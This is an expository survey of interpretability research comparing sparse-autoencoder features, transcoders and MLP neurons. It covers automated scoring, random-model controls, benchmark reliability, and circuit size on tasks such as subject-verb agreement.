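Bricken and colleagues had one author score neurons and features from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. The rater looked at text from across each unit's range of activation, because a neuron that seems to respond to one thing at its strongest activations can respond to several at weaker ones. Across 162 units, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues consider scores above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is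 large and concerns actual MLP neurons, but it comes from one rater and a very small model.

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from a Slack channel whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the experimenters ablated it, and some passages shaded by activation. They wrote a description and rated the unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. Some units were a random sample, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and Bias in Bios, in which a classifier predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The mean ratings were:

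| Units | Output coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for Bias in Bios | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Random features scored about 20 points higher than random coordinates. Choosing units by their effect on a task raised the features' ratings by 10 to 29 points but hardly changed the coordinates' ratings. The lower two rows matter more than the first for circuits, because a circuit consists of units chosen this way.

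The Bias in Bios features may have scored best because their topics were obvious. One responds to words associated with women in women's biographies, and another to words about nursing. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters tended to describe a feature by its topic and overlook grammatical patterns, such as a response to plural nouns, which would lower the scores of the agreement features. Marks and colleagues also say that their choice of raters certainly influenced the results.

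The bigger problem is that the paper's "neurons", in the left-hand column, are output coordinates. The ratings show that SAE features are easier to interpret than output coordinates in Pythia-70M, but they don't show how the model's actual neurons would have scored.

### Descriptions written and tested by language models

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to rate. In automated scoring, one language model (the explainer) gets passages on which a neuron or feature is active and writes a description. A second model (the scorer) uses the description to predict where the same neuron or feature is active in new passages. The score measures how good these predictions are.

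The prediction task can be set in several ways. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 to explain neurons, the scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the true values. This takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed two tasks that need less. In detection, the scorer identifies which passages contain tokens that activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

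A high score means that someone can describe when a unit is active, but it doesn't guarantee that the unit stands for one concept. For example, one neuron in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Suppose a detection test has 50 passages that activate it, 12 of which are citations, and 50 that don't, none of which contain citations. With the description "academic citations", a perfect scorer would get the 12 and the 50 right, for an accuracy of 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the description "citations, dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean text", accuracy could approach 100%, although the neuron is just as polysemantic.

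Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used this kind of scoring to compare SAEs trained on MLP outputs with transcoders trained on the same MLPs. They used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, and scored about 500 features per dictionary. For each feature, the explainer was given 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, drawn evenly from ten levels of activation. The scorer was given 50 passages in which the feature was active and 50 in which it was inactive. On Pythia-160M, with 32 features active per token, SAE features scored 74.6% on fuzzing and 70.2% on detection, and transcoder features scored 85.4% and 78.7%. The descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at lower activations than those of SAE features.

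They obtained slightly higher scores with a skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the MLP's input to the transcoder's output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

Its features scored 86.4% on fuzzing and 80.9% on detection. The advantage over SAEs was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where fuzzing accuracy was 84.6%, against 80.5% for SAEs. The scores don't cover the part of the output that goes through $W_{\text{skip}}$, because it has no features and so no descriptions to test.

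This experiment compares two kinds of feature and includes no neurons. For neurons, Paulo and colleagues refer to the 2024 work, in which SAE features scored much better even when only the most active neurons in each layer counted. The results of Ameisen and colleagues favor features less clearly. As a baseline for their cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. They found neurons more interpretable at higher activations, and at some threshold the neurons' automated scores roughly matched those of the features. But removing the lower activations made the reconstruction of the MLP outputs worse, because those activations also contributed to the outputs. A dictionary similarly gains interpretability but introduces reconstruction error. How interpretable neurons look next to features therefore depends a good deal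 on how much low-level activity each method discards.

Neurons also score higher with better descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues (2024) generated several candidate descriptions of each neuron from different subsets of its most activating examples and selected the ones that scored best. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the selected descriptions to get an inexpensive explainer. Many neurons therefore do have usable descriptions, and some of the low scores in earlier work may be due to the explainer. However, the method relies on each neuron's strongest activations, where a neuron that responds to several concepts is most likely to look as if it responds to only one.

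### The control with random transformers

If automated scores measured what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing would score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and of several random versions of each model. One random version was the model at initialization. In another, they replaced all the weights with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrices, and in a third they kept the trained token embeddings and replaced the rest in the same way.

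They also ran a control that should fail. They used the trained model but gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, so the word "cat" had a different vector each time it appeared.

They sampled 100 features per SAE and scored them mainly by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one (0.5 is chance). On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar. The scores matched less closely for small models, and on Pythia-70M the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

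A random network can produce describable features because it still treats the same token the same way each time. If "cat" always enters as the same vector, some direction in a later layer is likely to reflect its presence. An SAE can find that direction, and the description "the token cat" will then be accurate. To measure how much each feature depends on a single token, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation over the tokens in its top examples. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

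The paper also cites a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or tied to a particular input symbol, so a random network has less meaningful structure to carry over from its input. This suggests that the control's results reflect the properties of language as much as those of SAEs, since a rare token in text is often already a meaningful concept.

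The control undermines the inference that a dictionary with a high average score has found what the model learned to compute. It doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find only trivial features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that. It also doesn't overturn the comparison between features and neurons, because their experiment includes no neurons and the earlier ratings compare both kinds of unit within the same trained model. But it makes the features' advantage less impressive, because if a dictionary contains many single-token features, they will raise its average score while explaining little beyond what a reader could see in the prompt. A stricter comparison would match neurons and features on token entropy before scoring them.

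### Random dictionaries and unreliable benchmarks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the dictionary instead of the model. It trained three kinds of baseline SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The first had its decoder frozen at random directions, the second had its encoder directions frozen, and the third was "soft-frozen", meaning that its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained SAEs.

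The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees from its random start. If $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that would be useful to the SAE, then $0.8r + 0.6u$ is permitted, and its cosine with $u$ is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The frozen decoder is a stricter constraint, but the encoder still learns freely, and the encoder alone determines when a feature is active. Freezing the encoder's directions is therefore the most direct challenge to a score based on activations.

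In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the scores as implemented in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, which changed the sample of 1,000 features. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. By his calculation, two dictionaries scored once each must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. If other scoring pipelines are similarly noisy, the gap of roughly four points or more between SAEs and skip transcoders is too large to be noise.

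The automated score can separate very different dictionaries, but it isn't precise enough to choose between similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each, and found that the score varied more with the training seed and the point in training than with the variant.

Two other benchmarks did much worse. Both are based on work by Marks and colleagues and test whether ablating a few features removes one concept from a classifier without affecting the others. When Chanin ablated 500 features, the scores on both benchmarks fell as the SAE trained, as if training were making it worse. He also built synthetic data with known features, on which one of the two benchmarks ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable benchmark was a version of sparse probing that measures how well a handful of features can classify text across 113 datasets.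 Chanin could not test automated interpretability on the synthetic data, because synthetic activations have no corresponding text to describe.

In his most telling experiment for circuits, Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature kept its activations but wrote another feature's direction into the model. The automated interpretability score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle. (An SAE with random weights and the same number of active features scored 0.694.) The shuffle lowered the SAE's score on the RAVEL benchmark from 0.697 to 0.290. RAVEL tests whether changing features changes one fact about an entity without changing others.

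In an attribution graph, a feature's outgoing edges depend on its decoder direction. Shuffling the decoder would give almost every feature the wrong edges, but each would keep its label and high rating. Human raters who look only at activating text would also miss this change, or a swap of a neuron's output weights. Dunefsky and colleagues, who judged their transcoder features from activating examples, call the method an imperfect but reasonable proxy. It is a proxy for how readable a unit's activations are, and they can be readable even if no one knows what the unit does in the computation.

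## Circuit size compared on the same task

Ratings of single units don't show how many units a circuit needs, because a feature can have an excellent label and still account for very little of a behaviour. To measure circuit size, researchers take one model and one task, rank the candidate units by estimated effect, and add units from the top of the list until the circuit reaches a given faithfulness. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement and found that feature circuits were far smaller than neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues used the same task and found little difference. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as a neuron.

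### The agreement benchmark

Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "The parents" (which the model should continue with "are") and "The parent" (with "is"). A unit that responds to parents in general therefore changes little between them and gets a low score, while a unit that responds to plural subjects gets a high one. The benchmark has four sentence types:

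| Sentence type | Example input | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

In the last two types, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue the third example with "do".

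### Features and output coordinates in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues built one set of circuits from SAE features and another from output coordinates, which they call neurons, using the same scoring method for both. They then tested the circuits on held-out sentences. Units in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, which may not appear in the new sentences, so they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward.

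Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 output coordinates. In the circuit completeness test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, but doing the same with output coordinates required ablating hundreds.

Error nodes affect these two tests in opposite ways. In the completeness test, the result held even when the researchers left every error node intact. Intact error nodes keep whatever information they contain about the subject's number, which makes the performance harder to destroy, so they can't explain the features' advantage. In the faithfulness test, however, error nodes help the feature circuits that include them.

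Marks and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test without error nodes. Removing all of them severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness a feature circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage, so most of the harm came from removing the residual-stream errors. This is expected, because later layers receive all their input from the residual stream. Some of the small feature circuits' faithfulness therefore comes from error vectors that nobody has labelled.

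A circuit also has to be small enough to annotate. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold and got a circuit of 86 nodes, including some error nodes. They describe two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help carry this information to the end of the clause. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase overlaps heavily with this one, which suggests that the model processes the two constructions similarly.

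This is a useful hypothesis about the model, but the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that ablating everything else removes about four fifths of the performance. The circuit the researchers could read is much less faithful than those in the main comparison, which averages over the four sentence types.

### Editing a classifier

If feature circuits are small and readable, someone should be able to find an unwanted part and remove it. Marks and colleagues tested this with their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either profession or gender.

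They then computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's accuracy on this same data. They inspected each feature and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote language associated with women. They could then also retrain the classifier on the original data. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignored gender would have 50% accuracy at predicting gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among these four groups.

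| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 output coordinates chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender, even though the researchers had no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Choosing features by their own judgment worked at least as well as using gender labels to choose 55 features.

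"Sparse Feature Circuits" abandoned the version with output coordinates because essentially none of them were interpretable. It instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 coordinates with the largest effect on gender predictions. This selection used information that SHIFT didn't have, but the result was still much worse.

The experiment is good evidence that SAE features are more useful than output coordinates for this kind of editing. The limit of 55 units put the coordinates at a disadvantage, though. If a concept is spread over hundreds of coordinates, as the agreement results suggest is common, removing 55 leaves most of it in place. The experiment also didn't test MLP neurons, so it can't show whether a person could have found and removed the gender signal there.

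### Using the actual neurons

Arora and colleagues ran the agreement test on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, building on the code of Marks and colleagues. They again compared SAE features with output coordinates, and added the MLP's hidden activations, which are neurons in the strict sense. The SAEs came from a public collection, Llama Scope, and had eight times as many features as the vectors had dimensions. An SAE circuit could include a reconstruction error as a single node if the error's score was high enough.

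With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates at similar faithfulness and completeness. This removed most of the size gap between neurons and SAE features, though the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

Arora and colleagues attribute the 100-fold difference to the privileged basis: the nonlinearity gives the model a reason to line up its computations with neurons, but not with output coordinates. Suppose one neuron detects plural subjects and adds the vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to the output, and later layers measure plurality along the same direction. If the neuron's activation rises by 1, the metric also rises by

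$$0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.$$

A circuit of neurons can capture this with one node. A circuit of output coordinates needs all four as nodes, because each accounts for 0.25. Real outputs in this model have 4,096 coordinates, and one neuron's effect can be spread over most of them.

The distribution of scores fits this explanation. Neuron scores were more spread out than those of the other units and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons covered more of the total effect. The top-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly through the model's depth, while the top MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

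### How RelP scores a neuron

To close the remaining gap, Arora and colleagues changed the scoring method from integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes in their setup, to RelP (relevance patching), which needs one. They developed RelP at the same time as Jafari and colleagues.

RelP computes gradients through a modified version of the model in which the nonlinear steps are frozen. Like the local replacement model for transcoders, it treats attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. It also needs a rule for the neurons' own nonlinearity, which in Llama is based on the function

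$$\text{SiLU}(g) = g \cdot s(g), \qquad s(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

RelP computes $s(g)$ once and treats it as a constant, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number. The resulting slope can differ greatly from the ordinary gradient. For example, SiLU reaches its minimum of about $-0.28$ at $g \approx -1.28$, where the ordinary gradient is zero. A method that uses this gradient would give no credit to anything that affects $g$. With $s(g)$ frozen at about 0.22, the slope is 0.22, so whatever affects $g$ can still receive credit.

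The score of a neuron $v$ is then its change between the two inputs multiplied by the gradient of the metric in the modified model:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial m_{\text{modified}}}{\partial v}.$$

Llama's MLPs require one more rule because they are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the MLP's input: $h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$. Take $g = 2$ and $u = 3$. Then $s(g) \approx 0.88$ and $h \approx 0.88 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.28$. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives

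$$g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = 5.28, \qquad u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = 5.28.$$

Together, the two factors receive 10.56 in credit for an output of 5.28. The credit would double every time a path went through a gated MLP, so after ten layers it would be 1,024 times too large, and early neurons would look far too important. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these multiplications. In this example, each factor then gets 2.64, for the correct total of 5.28.

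With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. RelP only slightly improved the results for SAEs on MLP outputs and didn't improve them for SAEs on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues conclude that neuron circuits are as small as SAE circuits. They used the modified model only to choose the nodes and then measured faithfulness and completeness in the original model, so the modified model can't have inflated this result.

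Neurons also did well when the researchers found circuits without paired inputs, by measuring each unit's effect relative to zero. This is closer to how people would study behaviours that have no obvious counterpart sentence.

The results on other models are a little less favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SAEs with about 16,000 features for both models and also about 65,000 for the 2B model. Neuron circuits on the 2B model were again roughly 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. However, the paper describes neurons as approaching the performance of SAE features or remaining competitive with it, so the features may keep a small lead. Wider SAEs didn't give noticeably smaller circuits.

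The two agreement studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that SAE features give much smaller circuits than output coordinates. Arora and colleagues also showed that output coordinates are a poor stand-in for neurons, which removes the main reason to believe that features give much smaller circuits than neurons. But they tested different models from the other study, and they suggest that gated MLPs may make neurons sparser. Pythia-70M has no gated MLPs, so neurons might do worse there. The agreement test also didn't include transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, the dictionaries most directly meant to replace neurons.

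### A neuron circuit for state capitals

Arora and colleagues also tried to reproduce a well-known result obtained with cross-layer transcoders. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) had traced how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The resulting graph contained a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced each one with RelP. They kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand.

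The graph for Dallas had 257 neurons. The researchers looked up the automatic descriptions of them that Choi and colleagues had published and picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These neurons fell into six groups that matched the categories in the earlier work: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor between $-4$ and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. For most of the 50 questions in the dataset, changing the activation of one particular neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model name the state instead of the capital.

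This shows that some neurons have specific roles a person can recognise, even in a task with an intermediate reasoning step, but not that the whole circuit is readable. The 23 neurons are 9% of the graph, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Some labels are also loose. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

Neurons are harder to label partly because many can be positive or negative, whereas an SAE feature is either active or zero. Neuron descriptions therefore come in pairs, one for each sign. In the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, one neuron is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is negative for plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive for plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of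 its negative side mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts", so the researchers had to read the examples themselves to see the connection to grammar.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better descriptions of neurons and a principled way to group them, and have since built an automated pipeline for both. They also argue that new dictionary methods should always be compared against neurons as a baseline. They note that Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons only after setting low activations to zero and never ran their tracing method on the full set of neurons.

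### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A small and faithful circuit may still differ for every input, or it may contain units that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani measured both on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must identify which of two people received something.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, the circuit consisted of the top-scoring units, usually the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. A task's circuit is called consistent if it covers a large share of the average per-example circuit, and specific if ablating it hurts its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

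Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. With integrated gradients on five models, a task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but ablating it lowered accuracy on its own task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were less consistent but more specific, with a median coverage of 3.9% and an accuracy difference of 29.4 points.

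An appendix repeats the study with SAE features on Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had about 16,000 features each and covered the residual stream after every layer. "Necessity" in the table is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set of the same size, as a share of its normal accuracy. The range given for necessity covers four tasks. It leaves out IOI and a task with logical expressions, where necessity was near zero for both kinds of unit.

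| Gemma 2 2B, top 10% of units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Average share of each example's circuit covered | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Necessity | 0.61–1.03 | 0.57–0.75 |
| Specificity, as a share of normal accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, with most of the difference in consistency coming from addition. The same features mostly did not recur from example to example, although one would expect them to if each stood for one concept that a task always uses. Dictionaries with about 65,000 features did no better on the three tasks tested.

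The selection procedure produced much of the size difference, which makes the difference weaker evidence for features than it appears. The researchers scored only features that differed between an input and its altered version, which left about 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example. They took the top 10% of these, or 1,070 to 3,110 features. For neurons, they took 10% of all 239,616, or about 24,000. Each example's neuron circuit was therefore 8 to 22 times larger than its feature circuit from the start, and the final circuits differed by a factor of ten.

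Ablating the features still did similar damage with far fewer units, even though the researchers held the SAE errors fixed, which lets some information survive the ablation. At one layer, the errors made up 53% of the variance. A fair test of size would shrink the neuron circuits until their necessity fell and count the neurons left. Residual-stream features also represent what attention heads have contributed, while a neuron represents only part of what one MLP computes.

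The IOI result shows how a task-level circuit can miss the mechanism. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the template's wording, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

The choice of scoring method matters about as much as the choice of units. On average, the neuron circuits from integrated gradients and RelP shared only 16% of their combined neurons. A 200-neuron circuit with near-perfect scores is therefore one small set that works, and a different method may find another.

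### Training a model with sparse weights

Another way to get small circuits is to train the model to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The neurons can then serve as nodes, without a dictionary or a reconstruction error.

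Sparse weights make a model less capable for its size, and the resulting circuits describe the specially trained model rather than an existing one. Arora and colleagues see a milder version of the same idea in ordinary models such as mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their MLPs for each token and so already limit how many neurons can take part in a computation.

### What a node count leaves out

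A node count doesn't account for how many candidates the nodes were chosen from. Pythia-70M has 512 output coordinates at each of 18 locations, or 9,216 per token. The dictionaries of Marks and colleagues have 64 times as many features, or about 590,000. Picking out one coordinate takes about 13 yes-or-no questions, compared with about 19 for one feature. A list of 100 features therefore takes 1,900 questions, and a list of 1,500 coordinates takes about 20,000. The feature circuit is still smaller, but by a factor of about 10 instead of 15.

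The larger burden is the dictionary itself, because a feature has no meaning without its encoder and decoder vectors. For Pythia-70M, these vectors contain about 600 million numbers, more than eight times the model's own parameter count. Marks and colleagues call training the SAEs the main obstacle to using their method on larger models, although anyone can reuse a public set. Li and Subramani tested features on only one of their five models, mainly because the other four would have needed more than 100 new SAEs.

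Finding the edges also takes more compute when the dictionary is wide. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less compute-intensive method, which predicts each feature from the features at an earlier location and keeps only the strongest connections. The compute it needs still grows with the square of the dictionary's width, so going from 16,000 to 65,000 features takes about 16 times as much.

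A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges as well as neurons, they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A graph of that size is too large for a person to read, even with good neuron labels. Comparing circuits only by node count therefore leaves out much of what a person would have to understand.

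Error nodes also distort the count, because each one in Llama 3.1 8B holds 4,096 numbers but counts as a single node. Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes in their SAE circuits and counted them this way, so their comparison, if anything, favors the SAEs.

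## Replacing whole MLP layers with transcoders

Replacing whole MLP layers with transcoders tests a dictionary more broadly than a circuit for one task does. A circuit for subject-verb agreement needs only the features relevant to agreement, so a dictionary can do well on that task and still miss most of what the model computes. In the broader test, researchers use a transcoder instead of the MLP's neurons to compute the layer's output, then measure how much the model's predictions change on ordinary text. Replacing a single MLP has little effect on the predictions, but replacing all of them at once changes many.

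### One layer at a time

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs for GPT-2 small and for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one MLP's output with each dictionary's output and measured how much the next-token loss rose on 3.2 million tokens of web text. They trained both kinds of dictionary with several sparsity penalties so that they could compare losses at similar L0. The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, although their task was harder because only the SAEs received the MLP's true output as input.

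The comparison gave transcoders an advantage because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used the same rate for the SAEs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release later found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders did worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with features from an SAE trained on the MLP's input. They rated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

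In one case study, Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with MLP neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that MLP10, an MLP layer near the end of the model, matters a lot for this task. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form and separately ranked MLP10's neurons and its transcoder's features by how much their activation varied across the prompts. They then kept the top $k$ units, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones.

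A handful of features recovered most of the performance, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. The features with the most variable activations were also easy to interpret, since each is active for starting years in a certain range and promotes the years that follow. But performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added. That feature promoted all the two-digit endings about equally, and the researchers also reported results without it. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance.

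Some of the gap between features and neurons in this experiment may come from ablating units by setting them to zero, which disrupts neurons more than features. Most transcoder features are already at zero on any given token, while GPT-2's neurons rarely are, so zeroing thousands of neurons takes the layer far from its normal state even if none of them carries information about the year. Mean ablation would have been fairer.

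### All layers at once

When transcoders replace every MLP, their errors build up. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but it receives a residual stream that earlier transcoders have distorted.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder that had 10 million features. Attention ran as usual, and they added no error terms to correct the result. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts.

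That number depends on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew them at random from a public dataset of pretraining-style text, then kept only those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes obvious continuations, which the replacement model would probably match more often. Requiring a correct prediction removes the original model's errors, many of which are probably hard to match because several tokens have similar probabilities. The rate on unfiltered text could therefore be higher or lower. 50% is far above chance with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but a model that gives a different answer half the time can't substitute for the original.

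The match rate rose with the number of features. Cross-layer transcoders had a higher match rate than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Thresholded neurons (those with activations below a cutoff set to zero) did worse than both.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured reconstruction error, averaged over layers. For the 18-layer model, the largest dictionary left about 11.5% unexplained with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary three times as large, with 30 million features, left 21.7% unexplained even with 235 active per token. The 50% match rate is for the smaller model, where reconstruction was much better.

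Cross-layer transcoders are large because each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. They have about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, where $L$ is the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU), and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. With equal training compute, they found cross-layer transcoders better than per-layer ones on some measures and comparable on others.

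### Completeness and replacement scores

The attribution graphs come from the local replacement model, which adds the errors back in, so its output always matches the original model's. How much of the influence in a graph comes from errors varies. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, both based on the influence matrix they also use for pruning.

The entry $B_{tn}$ of this matrix is the influence of node $n$ on node $t$ over all paths, computed from the absolute, normalized edge values. If output token $l$ has weight $p_l$ (its probability, scaled so that the weights sum to 1), the influence of node $n$ on the output is

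$$I_n = \sum_l p_l\, B_{ln}.$$

Only token embeddings and errors have no incoming edges. All influence therefore starts at one or the other, and their totals sum to 1. The replacement score is the part that starts at the prompt's tokens:

$$R = \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{embeddings}} I_n = 1 - \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{errors}} I_n.$$

The graph completeness score looks at one step at a time. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from errors, then

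$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t},$$

where $t$ runs over features and output tokens, and an output token counts with its weight $p_t$.

For example, a graph might have a single chain, token → feature 1 → feature 2 → output, with an error supplying 20% of the input at each of the three steps. Each node then gets 80% of its input from non-error sources, so $C = 0.8$. But tracing influence back from the output loses a fifth of what remains at each step, so only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ of it reaches the token, and $R \approx 0.51$.

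Ameisen and colleagues give these values for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each case:

| | Average path length | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

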